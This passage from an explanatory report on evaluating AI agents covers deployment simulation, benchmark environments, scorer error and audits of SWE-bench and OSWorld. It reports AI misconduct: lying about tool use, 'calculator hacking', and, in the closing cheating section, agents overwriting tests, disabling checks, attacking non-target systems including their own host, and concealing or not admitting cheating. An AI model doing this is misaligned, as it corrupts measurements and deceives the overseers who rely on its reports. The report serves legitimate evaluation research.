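and the real rate after release is r_c(X). Williams and colleagues measure the distance between them with a multiplicative error, the larger of predicted/real and real/predicted. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 has an error of 2 if the real rate is 10 or 40, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. This suits rare behaviours, for which a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point can mean a tenfold increase. A count of zero would make the error infinite, so they estimate a rate from K cases in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

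The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The sample was narrower than all ChatGPT use because Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats, programming agents and conversations with attached files. They regenerated a single reply in each conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would have reacted to it.

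The team's forecasts for the two earlier releases it studied were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new predictions after it. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the day after the second registration, so the final forecasts were still blind to the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

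The simplest use of a forecast is to learn whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of adversarial prompts, which were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. For categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the adversarial prompts.

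Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the adversarial prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where the prompts drew no violations from any model and so indicated no direction of change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better at this, but by less than the percentages suggest.

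Across 60 pairs of category and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly means that the simulation distinguished common misbehaviours from rare ones. A developer already knows which are common from the previous model, so a harder test is whether the simulation predicts rates more accurately than assuming they will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, meaning that a result at least this favourable would arise about two times in three if the methods were equally good).

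Five of the 20 categories show why. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real | Error of the forecast | Error if assumed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
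| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation detected a threefold rise in lies about tools, the kind of change a developer most needs to know about before release. It did worse than the old rate where little changed, because the old rate was already close and the simulation has some error of its own. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its estimate was closer than the old rate in 8. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

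The simulation's forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 21 times higher. A developer who relied on that forecast would have believed the problem nearly solved when it had tripled. However, Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period, so the audit's success rests on one fairly common example.

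An error like this could have two causes. Users may ask the new model for different things, or the simulated environment may differ from the real service. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. Comparing this run with GPT-5.4's real rate isolates the environment, because the model and the prompts are the same. Comparing it with the run on GPT-5.2's prefixes isolates the prompts, because the model and the environment are the same. As ratios, the two parts multiply to give the full error:

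r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

Errors from the prompts and the environment can also cancel out. If old prompts halve the predicted rate and a faulty environment doubles it, the forecast looks perfect. In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. They have also tested ways to simulate the tools that agents use. The finding about prompts may not hold for later models, since the GPT-5 releases were similar products and a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

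Outsiders can't use OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replays correctly identified which of two models would behave better. An outside auditor could use results this accurate to rank problems roughly, but not to check a developer's exact figures. WildChat's conversations all came from ChatGPT users, and nobody has shown that the collection works as well for other companies' models or for agents.

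### Behaviour too rare to sample

However good the simulation, the sample has to contain the behaviour. If it occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of missing it in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs this to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations therefore requires a sample of about 100,000 conversations.

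An automated audit could overlook a behaviour that appears only once, or mistake it for noise. Williams and colleagues also set a threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but they needed around 700,000 conversations to support it. They assumed only that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of the company's experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

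Reliably catching a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would take a sample of 30 million, and a simulation of one million would have only a 10% chance of including it. But a service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. The developer can deal with these after release if they are rude replies, but not if they give someone working instructions for a weapon.

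Statistical methods can estimate the rate of rare behavior from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws from a distorted source and then corrects for the distortion. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. They sample from this version and weight each reply by the real model's probability of producing it, divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply once in 100 attempts, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. The estimated rate for the real model is then one in ten million, based on about 100 harmful replies in 10,000 samples from the unsafe version.

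This estimates how a model responds to a given prompt, so someone still has to find the dangerous prompts. Ordinary conversations are a poor place to look, because an attacker searches for whatever works and then repeats it. A request that defeats a model's safeguards might appear in none of this year's conversations and in thousands next week, after someone posts it online, so its past frequency is almost useless for estimating the risk. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a tool it didn't have at the time.

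OpenAI therefore treats deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing and targeted work on rare risks. Even a perfect sample of ChatGPT conversations might not contain any attempt to break into a company like the one in the institute's threat model, so the institute has to stage the attack itself, with a network for the agent to break into.

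## Building the environment

To stage its attack, the institute needs a simulated company with machines, accounts, passwords and files. The airline needs a database of bookings, the tools to change it and someone to play the customer. Most agent tests need the same basic parts, and the designer has to decide how closely each part should match its real counterpart.

| Part | What realism adds | What it costs | Effect on reproducibility |
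|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent has to find what matters among old messages and irrelevant files | People have to write the material and keep names, dates and amounts consistent | Little, if every run starts from the same saved copy |
| Tools | The agent meets the awkward software it will use in service | Installation, licences and upkeep | Results can change with a tool's version |
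| Permissions | The agent can make the mistakes that real access allows | More harmful actions to contain and more shortcuts to close | Little, if the settings are part of the saved copy |
| Time and budget limits | The score reflects what someone would really pay for | Long runs are expensive | Limits in minutes depend on server speed; limits in steps or tokens do not |
| Simulated people | The agent has to ask questions and cope with confusion | Extra model calls, and checks against real people | Replies vary between runs and between models |
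| Other systems | Information is scattered, and can change during the task | Someone has to build and host copies | Good with hosted copies, poor with live services |
| Reset | Each run meets the same conditions as the first | Storage, and waiting time between runs | Without it, one run can alter the next |

### A simulated desktop

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of desktop computer work, shows how designers combine these parts. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank account, and the traveller's personal details from an old claim. A new email can arrive midway and change what the agent should do.

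The original OSWorld benchmark started each task from a snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, the snapshot fixes the files, the open programs and the window layout. OSWorld 2.0 adds 31 websites hosted by its designers, including imitations of Gmail and Slack. The designers renamed most of these sites (Gmail became MailHub), partly because an agent that closed a tab might otherwise end up on the real Gmail.

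Each site keeps its contents in a structured text file tied to a browser cookie. Before a run, a setup program loads the starting contents. The agent then uses the site through the browser, as a person would, and afterwards the scorer reads the final contents. A reset restores the file and deletes anything the agent uploaded. Because each run has its own cookie, many agents can use one site at once without seeing each other's changes.

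Ten of the tasks change while the agent is working. In a purchasing task, a manager posts budget rules in a chat channel, later makes an exception for one item, and then raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the channel only once will fill in the order form incorrectly. This kind of realism is easy to reproduce because the designers write the messages in advance.

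A test environment's limits need as much thought as its content. Yuan and colleagues gave agents 150, 300 or 500 steps, and GPT-5.5's completion rate stayed near 14% at all three, so the step limit was not restricting its performance. How a step was defined mattered more for Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 13.9% of tasks when each step allowed one action and 18.2% when it could send several at once. Money also limits testing, since Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark.

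Permissions determine what counts as a legitimate solution. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by reading an application's internal data through the browser's programming tools. That could be ingenuity or cheating, depending on what the user would have allowed. The designer should decide beforehand what is allowed, and either state the rule or remove the access. The airline's case is simpler because the test account should have exactly the permissions that the deployed agent will have.

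### The checklist for valid tasks

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience of broken agent tests to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, scoring and reporting. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had faults in task validity.

The prompt should state the exact version of any software the agent will use, because commands that work in one version may fail in another. Outside services have to stay available and accept enough requests. In WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, request limits stopped agents from finishing tasks. If a service fails during a run, the test software should detect this and end the run, so that the evaluator does not mistake an outage for the agent's inability to do the task. The evaluator can then repeat the run, but should report how often this happened. An outage is more likely to interrupt a long run, so repeating interrupted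 runs leaves short runs overrepresented in the results.

The environment should also contain nothing left over from an earlier task, and the agent should have no access to the answers. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast programs for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them by looking outside its allotted space. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine, but an agent could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password. It could therefore replace every test with one that always passed and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. A safer design copies the tests onto the machine only after the agent has finished.

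Designers should also freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. If tasks rely on live websites, changes to the sites can break them, as happened with some browser tasks in the original OSWorld. For OSWorld 2.0, Yuan and colleagues publish each release with a list of the exact versions of its tasks, websites, code and system image. They issue a new release for each correction and regard scores as comparable only within one release.

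Even scores from the same release can come from slightly different tests. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the same June 2026 release as Yuan and colleagues, but uses Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of some of the results. Yuan and colleagues had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as user and judge.

The remaining items are for designers to verify the expected answers and the set-up, write a reference solver (a program that completes the task automatically), and investigate odd results in pilot runs. For example, an easy task may be impossible if agents keep failing it, and the hard tasks may have a shortcut if agents succeed only on those.

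Zhu and colleagues found such a shortcut in CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. One kind of attack counted as successful if the application contacted a forbidden server. Agents passed this check so consistently in trial runs that the researchers looked for a fault and found that the agents could contact the server themselves from the same internal network. Blocking that access lowered success rates by 10%.

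### An agent that does nothing

An agent that returned no text scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed the 19 tasks, out of 50, in which the airline's policy forbids what the customer wants. In such a task, a competent agent looks up the reservation, checks the fare rules, refuses the request and explains why. The scorer records a success because the database is unchanged. An agent that crashes before its first message also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. The benchmark also checks whether the agent told the customer certain required facts, but these tasks specify none, so that check does not catch the crash.

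The fault also makes the scores of working agents hard to interpret. An agent could score 60%, or 30 tasks, by passing all 19 tasks with forbidden requests and only 11 of the 31 that required a change (35%), or by passing 10 of the forbidden requests and 20 of the 31 (65%). The first agent may be nearly useless to the airline, while the second is better at changing bookings but often makes changes that the policy forbids. Only 6% of the tasks in the retail half of τ-bench reward inaction, so scores on the two halves aren't comparable either.

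Zhu and colleagues also class this as a scoring fault, because an unchanged database is too easy to match. But the designer can fix much of it in the tasks, for example by pairing each forbidden request with an almost identical one that the policy allows, such as the same change to a refundable ticket, and giving credit only for handling both correctly. An agent that does nothing then fails every pair, and so does one that grants every request. Either way, the airline should report the two kinds of request separately, because a wrongful grant costs it more money than a wrongful refusal.

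### Customers played by a model

At each turn, the model that plays the customer receives its private instructions and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. Unlike human volunteers, it is available at any hour and can repeat the same task hundreds of times, but it doesn't behave much like a real customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Differences in how the customers wrote may explain the gap. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o.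 Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, so the agent didn't have to work out what was missing, and they were less likely to accuse it of anything when the conversation went badly.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model on τ-bench's retail tasks, and the same agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who compares two agents using a different customer model for each could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents.

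An average can also hide customers whom the simulation represents badly. In the study with real people, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with Americans who spoke Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

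Better instructions do not easily make a simulated customer more realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. The model behaved more like real customers in some ways but less like them in others, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models specially trained to imitate people did not close the gap either.

Simulated users are more dependable in a narrower role. In OSWorld 2.0, the simulated user replies only when the agent asks a question, and answers from a fixed set of facts. In one task, a visa application includes a bank certificate for $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. A good agent stops and asks for a new certificate. Yuan and colleagues had people check simulated replies at 20 points in each of 20 tasks, and the reviewers accepted over 95% of the replies from every model tried.

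*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that consult their users while operating apps, describes a similar check, in which reviewers rejected only 4 of 312 replies. Even so, the same agent's score varied with the model playing the user, from 39.2% with GPT-4.1 to 44.5% with GPT-5.

The airline should test with both simulated and human customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with a simulator, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard ones, and checking whether the agents rank in the same order. Their volunteers were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a part, so an airline should recruit people who resemble its passengers.

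### Tools played by a model

Most simulated tools are ordinary programs. τ-bench's database, for example, gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request in the same state. People had to write that database, but a language model can do some of this work. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng et al., 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model decides what an environment should contain and what rules it should follow, then writes the program. A second agent checks that valid requests succeed and invalid ones fail, and a third fixes any errors. Human experts then cut the 450 candidates to 394 by removing duplicates and implausible or inconsistent environments. The finished programs run without a model and behave the same way every time.

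Another approach is to have a language model simulate the tools. It reads the agent's command and writes the output that the real system would probably have returned. This avoids writing a program for each tool and works for systems too large to copy. However, the model can be inconsistent. When simulating a booking database, it might confirm a reservation and, forty commands later, report that no such reservation exists, because it is generating plausible text rather than looking anything up.

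As part of their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues tested how realistic such tools can be. They wanted to forecast how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would behave when the company's own employees use it. A single Codex run can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and network services. Rebuilding all those systems is impractical, and connecting an untested model to the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

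They took about 120,000 Codex runs for which they had the complete state of the code, and had GPT-5.4 play the tools. They gave it four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could return the recorded output when the new agent issued the same command;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually execute commands that needed no network;
- a searchable database of commands and outputs from other runs;
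- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed another instance of GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without any help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of help they tested separately also improved the result.

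This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and a different judge might notice flaws it overlooks. Realistic output is also only a means to an accurate forecast. Williams and colleagues report that when they replayed GPT-5.4's own runs in the simulated environment, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. Those runs came from one company's programmers, and OpenAI could restore their code exactly, which an outside evaluator could rarely do.

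### Copies, live services and recordings

A designer who needs a booking system or a website in the test can build a frozen copy, connect the agent to the live service, or play back recorded responses. With a frozen copy, every agent is tested on the same system, and nothing the agent does affects a real customer. But the copy contains only what its designers thought to include, and it becomes outdated. The expense portal in OSWorld 2.0 will look the same in three years, while real expense portals may have changed.

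Live services have oddities that designers forget to include, and testing on them is the only way to learn whether an agent can handle the current web. But nobody can repeat such a test exactly, because sites change their layout, block automated visitors and accumulate a history that testers can't reset. An agent's mistake may also cancel a real booking. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues host the sites that hold a task's essential information and leave the open web available for searches. Their tasks should therefore remain solvable, although search results may change.

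Recordings are authentic and harmless, but they contain only the responses that an earlier agent requested. If each command from a new agent has a 98% chance of matching the recording, the chance that the agent stays on the recorded path for 100 steps is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Recordings work best for short exchanges, or as reference material for a simulated tool.

They are also a good source of realistic failures. Williams and colleagues note that agents often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly, so a test in which everything works may overstate how well they behave. The checklist's advice to stop a run when a service goes down still applies to accidental outages, which affect some agents and not others, but a designer can schedule the same recorded outage for every agent.

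The airline should run most of the test on a frozen copy of its booking system, with recorded outages added, and end with a small supervised trial on the live system. The institute has to rely on copies because it can't let an agent attack a real company, and it must also seal the simulated network off from the internet.

### Checks before the first real run

A new environment almost always has faults, and four checks will find many of them before they affect a score. The first is to have a person solve every task with only the instructions, tools and permissions that the agent will get. This person should not be the task's writer, who already knows where everything is. For OSWorld 2.0, two people independently completed each task and checked that the scoring covered the main steps. This check takes a long time for a task like the institute's 32-step network attack, which would take a person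 an estimated 20 hours. The institute could save the network's state at several points in the attack and give each section to a different tester.

Next, a reference solver should complete the task from start to finish and get full marks. For a flight change, this can be a short script that makes the right tool calls, with fixed lines in place of the simulated customer. For the network, it is a script that carries out the known attack, which also tests whether the testers' separate stretches connect. The designer should run the solver twice in a row. If it passes the first time and fails the second, the reset probably left something behind.

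The designer then runs an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. If it passes a task, that task rewards inaction, like 19 of the tasks in τ-bench. This check takes minutes and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench before anyone published a score.

Finally, real agents attempt the tasks, and people read the transcripts to decide whether the agent or the environment caused each failure and whether each success came from the intended ability. Yuan and colleagues piloted their tasks with several leading models and found solutions that the task writers had not expected. They revised the tasks or the scoring, and removed tasks that remained impossible or ambiguous. A few transcripts per task are not enough to find intermittent faults. If a tool breaks in 10% of runs, ten pilot runs have a 35% chance of missing the fault.

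Any repair can break something else, especially a repair to a tool that many tasks share. After each change, the designer should rerun the reference solver and the do-nothing agent on every task. This takes few resources because neither needs a person or a language model.

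## Scoring results and catching shortcuts

Even in a sound environment, a scorer can pass a failed run or fail a successful one. Which mistake is more likely depends on whether the scorer examines the agent's words, its code, the state in which it leaves the environment, or the quality of its work as judged by a model or a person.

### How each kind of scorer errs

The simplest scorers look for an expected piece of text in the agent's answer. Suppose a customer asks what a flight change will cost, and the correct answer is $54. A scorer that searches for "54" accepts "$154" and "not $54" but rejects "fifty-four dollars". It also accepts an answer that contains the airline's entire database, because the database includes the right text. Zhu and colleagues found that this trick works on 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks.

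Text matching also marks correct answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 5 of the 23 runs from WebArena, the agent had done the task. One agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked to find.

For programming tasks, the scorer usually runs the agent's code on test inputs, so it catches only the errors those inputs reveal. For example, ReLU, a function common in machine learning, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. KernelBench had a similar weakness because it compared each agent's program with a correct one on random inputs but varied only the numbers, not the size of the data or its arrangement in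 memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

A scorer that compares final states checks what the agent changed and ignores what it says. The designer has to allow for every acceptable end state and check that things outside the task, such as other customers' bookings, stayed the same. In Dong and colleagues' review, 8 of the 57 recorded failures from the original OSWorld were valid solutions that the state checks did not allow for.

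State checks can also rely on the wrong evidence. In one attack covered by CVE-Bench, the attacker makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and uses the delays to work out what it contains. The scorer passed any run that left the pause command in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it. Zhu and colleagues corrected this and removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points.

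A rubric divides the task into criteria and adds up the ones the agent met. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27 criteria per task. The usual error is a missing criterion. If the task asks for the shortest walking route and the rubric checks only the stops along the way, a driving route gets full marks.

Some criteria require judgement, such as whether an email suits its recipient, and evaluators often use a language model to assess these. A model judge is cheap and can accept wordings that nobody foresaw, but it also makes errors. WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A". Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model label the same 150 runs, and the two disagreed on 74 of them, either about whether the failure was genuine or about its cause. Text written by the agent may also mislead the judge.

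OSWorld 2.0 limited model judges to 11.5% of the total score and gave them yes-or-no questions. It tested each judge's prompt on correct results and near misses before accepting the prompt.

Human experts can follow an unusual solution and notice when the task itself is faulty, but they are slow and expensive, and they miss things. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem considered for SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark still included many faulty ones.

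### What scorer errors do to a result

Two numbers describe a scorer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. The reported success rate is made up of real successes that passed and real failures that passed by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an agent really succeeds in 30% of runs, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The measured success rate is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.5%, and about one in five of the measured successes is actually a failure.

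The same scorer can overstate one agent's performance and understate another's. An agent that never succeeds would score 10%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 86.5%. The errors cancel out at a true success rate of about 67%. Measured differences between agents also shrink, because each percentage point of true success adds only 0.85 points to the score.

False passes are especially damaging when the evaluator is looking for a rare ability. In the earlier example of the criminal group, the government institute would advise restricting a model that completed the network attack in 6.7% of attempts. With this scorer, a model that could never complete the attack would still appear to meet that threshold. The airline's bigger risk is a false pass that hides a costly error, such as a refund its policy forbids.

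If the evaluator knows how accurate the scorer is, the formula can be reversed:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 30%. To estimate the two accuracy figures, people must mark a sample of both passes and failures by hand. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so they could not estimate how many recorded successes were false. They found that 10.7% of the failures were really successes and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. If a benchmark with that share of mistaken failures reported a 20% success rate, the real rate would be 20% + 0.80 × 10.7%, or about 28.6%, assuming it had no false passes.

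The correction also assumes that the scorer is equally accurate on every agent. Suppose two agents both succeed 30% of the time, but one writes more convincing reports of its failures. If the scorer's specificity is 0.90 for the more convincing agent and 0.98 for the other, their scores are 35.5% and 29.9%. When a comparison is close, the evaluator should therefore check the scorer on each agent separately.

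### Audits of published benchmarks

Such errors are common in well-known tests. Zhu and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks and found scoring flaws in seven, and eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. They had selected popular benchmarks with public code, so the figures may not hold for agent tests in general. But developers cited these benchmarks when they released models.

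OpenAI has since audited two of the most widely used programming benchmarks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the description. For example, one description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

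If no agent could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen benchmark material in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

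OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than a year later, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set were broken. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an automated filter flagged 286 of the set's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit by one person, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

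OpenAI's figure could be too low because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, although the outside audit makes it harder to dismiss the findings as self-serving.

The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of that final score must have come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. Models may also have found the original repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

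### Partial and all-or-nothing scores

An accurate scorer can still produce two very different numbers from the same runs. OSWorld 2.0 gives each task a score s between 0 and 1, according to how many of its checkpoints the agent met. *RSIAgent* (2026), which reports results on the benchmark, sets out the two ways to combine the scores of N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

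Three agents' results on the full benchmark show how much the choice matters.

| Agent | Binary score (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but a clearly lower binary score, which means it makes about as much progress on tasks but finishes fewer of them.

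A small improvement in partial score can produce a large improvement in binary score. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent meets each with an independent probability of 95%. Its expected partial score is 95, but it completes the whole task only 25% of the time. At 98% per checkpoint, it completes the task 58% of the time. Real checkpoints aren't independent. Opus 4.8 met 55% of them and finished a fifth of the tasks, but it would have finished almost none if the checkpoints were independent.

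Confusing the two scores can make progress look much faster than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of a newer model, reports a score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score from a later release of the benchmark, and it covers only the 82 tasks that work offline. Comparing it with the earlier record completion rate of 20.6% would wrongly suggest that the completion rate had more than tripled. The 54.8% in the table is a closer comparison, though it covers all 108 tasks of the earlier release.

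How evaluators score faulty runs also matters. *RSIAgent* counted one of the 82 tasks as zero after a set-up failure left it without a valid score. That could lower the total by up to 1.2 points for a reason unrelated to the agent.

For the airline, the binary score should come first, because a customer who has paid for a change and received no ticket will be unhappy even if the agent completed 26 of 27 steps. The partial score helps the airline's engineers find where runs fail.

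### Cheating during a run

The scorer's errors become more serious when agents exploit them. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers built it, solving the task in a way that undermines the measurement. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines it as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. UK AISI adds that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

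CAISI's definition requires a solution, whereas UK AISI's also covers attempts that fail. The two organisations' rates are therefore not comparable.

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. They searched CAISI's old transcripts and found agents that had looked up walkthroughs of hacking exercises, installed newer versions of programs in which the bug was already fixed, and disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, some agents crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specified weakness. At least 4.8% of runs succeeded this way. On the other two benchmarks, each kind of cheating produced a success in at most 0.3% of runs.

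UK AISI looked for attempts in its own cyber tests, where the agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking systems that were not the target, including the one the agent was running on. All five models tested made such attempts, and no prompt had told them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

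| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The margin of error on GPT-5.4's figure is about 3 percentage points even if all its runs were independent, so the order of the top three is uncertain. UK AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

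A language model that read the full transcripts detected the attempts. UK AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had found. Because the monitor can miss attempts, the institute treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. That is reasonable only if there are fewer false alarms than misses. Suppose agents cheat in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 70% of those but also flags 5% of the other 90%. By the formula for scorer errors, the measured rate would be 7% + 4.5% = 11.5%, which is higher than the true 10%.

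Asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. The models did not consistently admit to their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained no sign of cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40%. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

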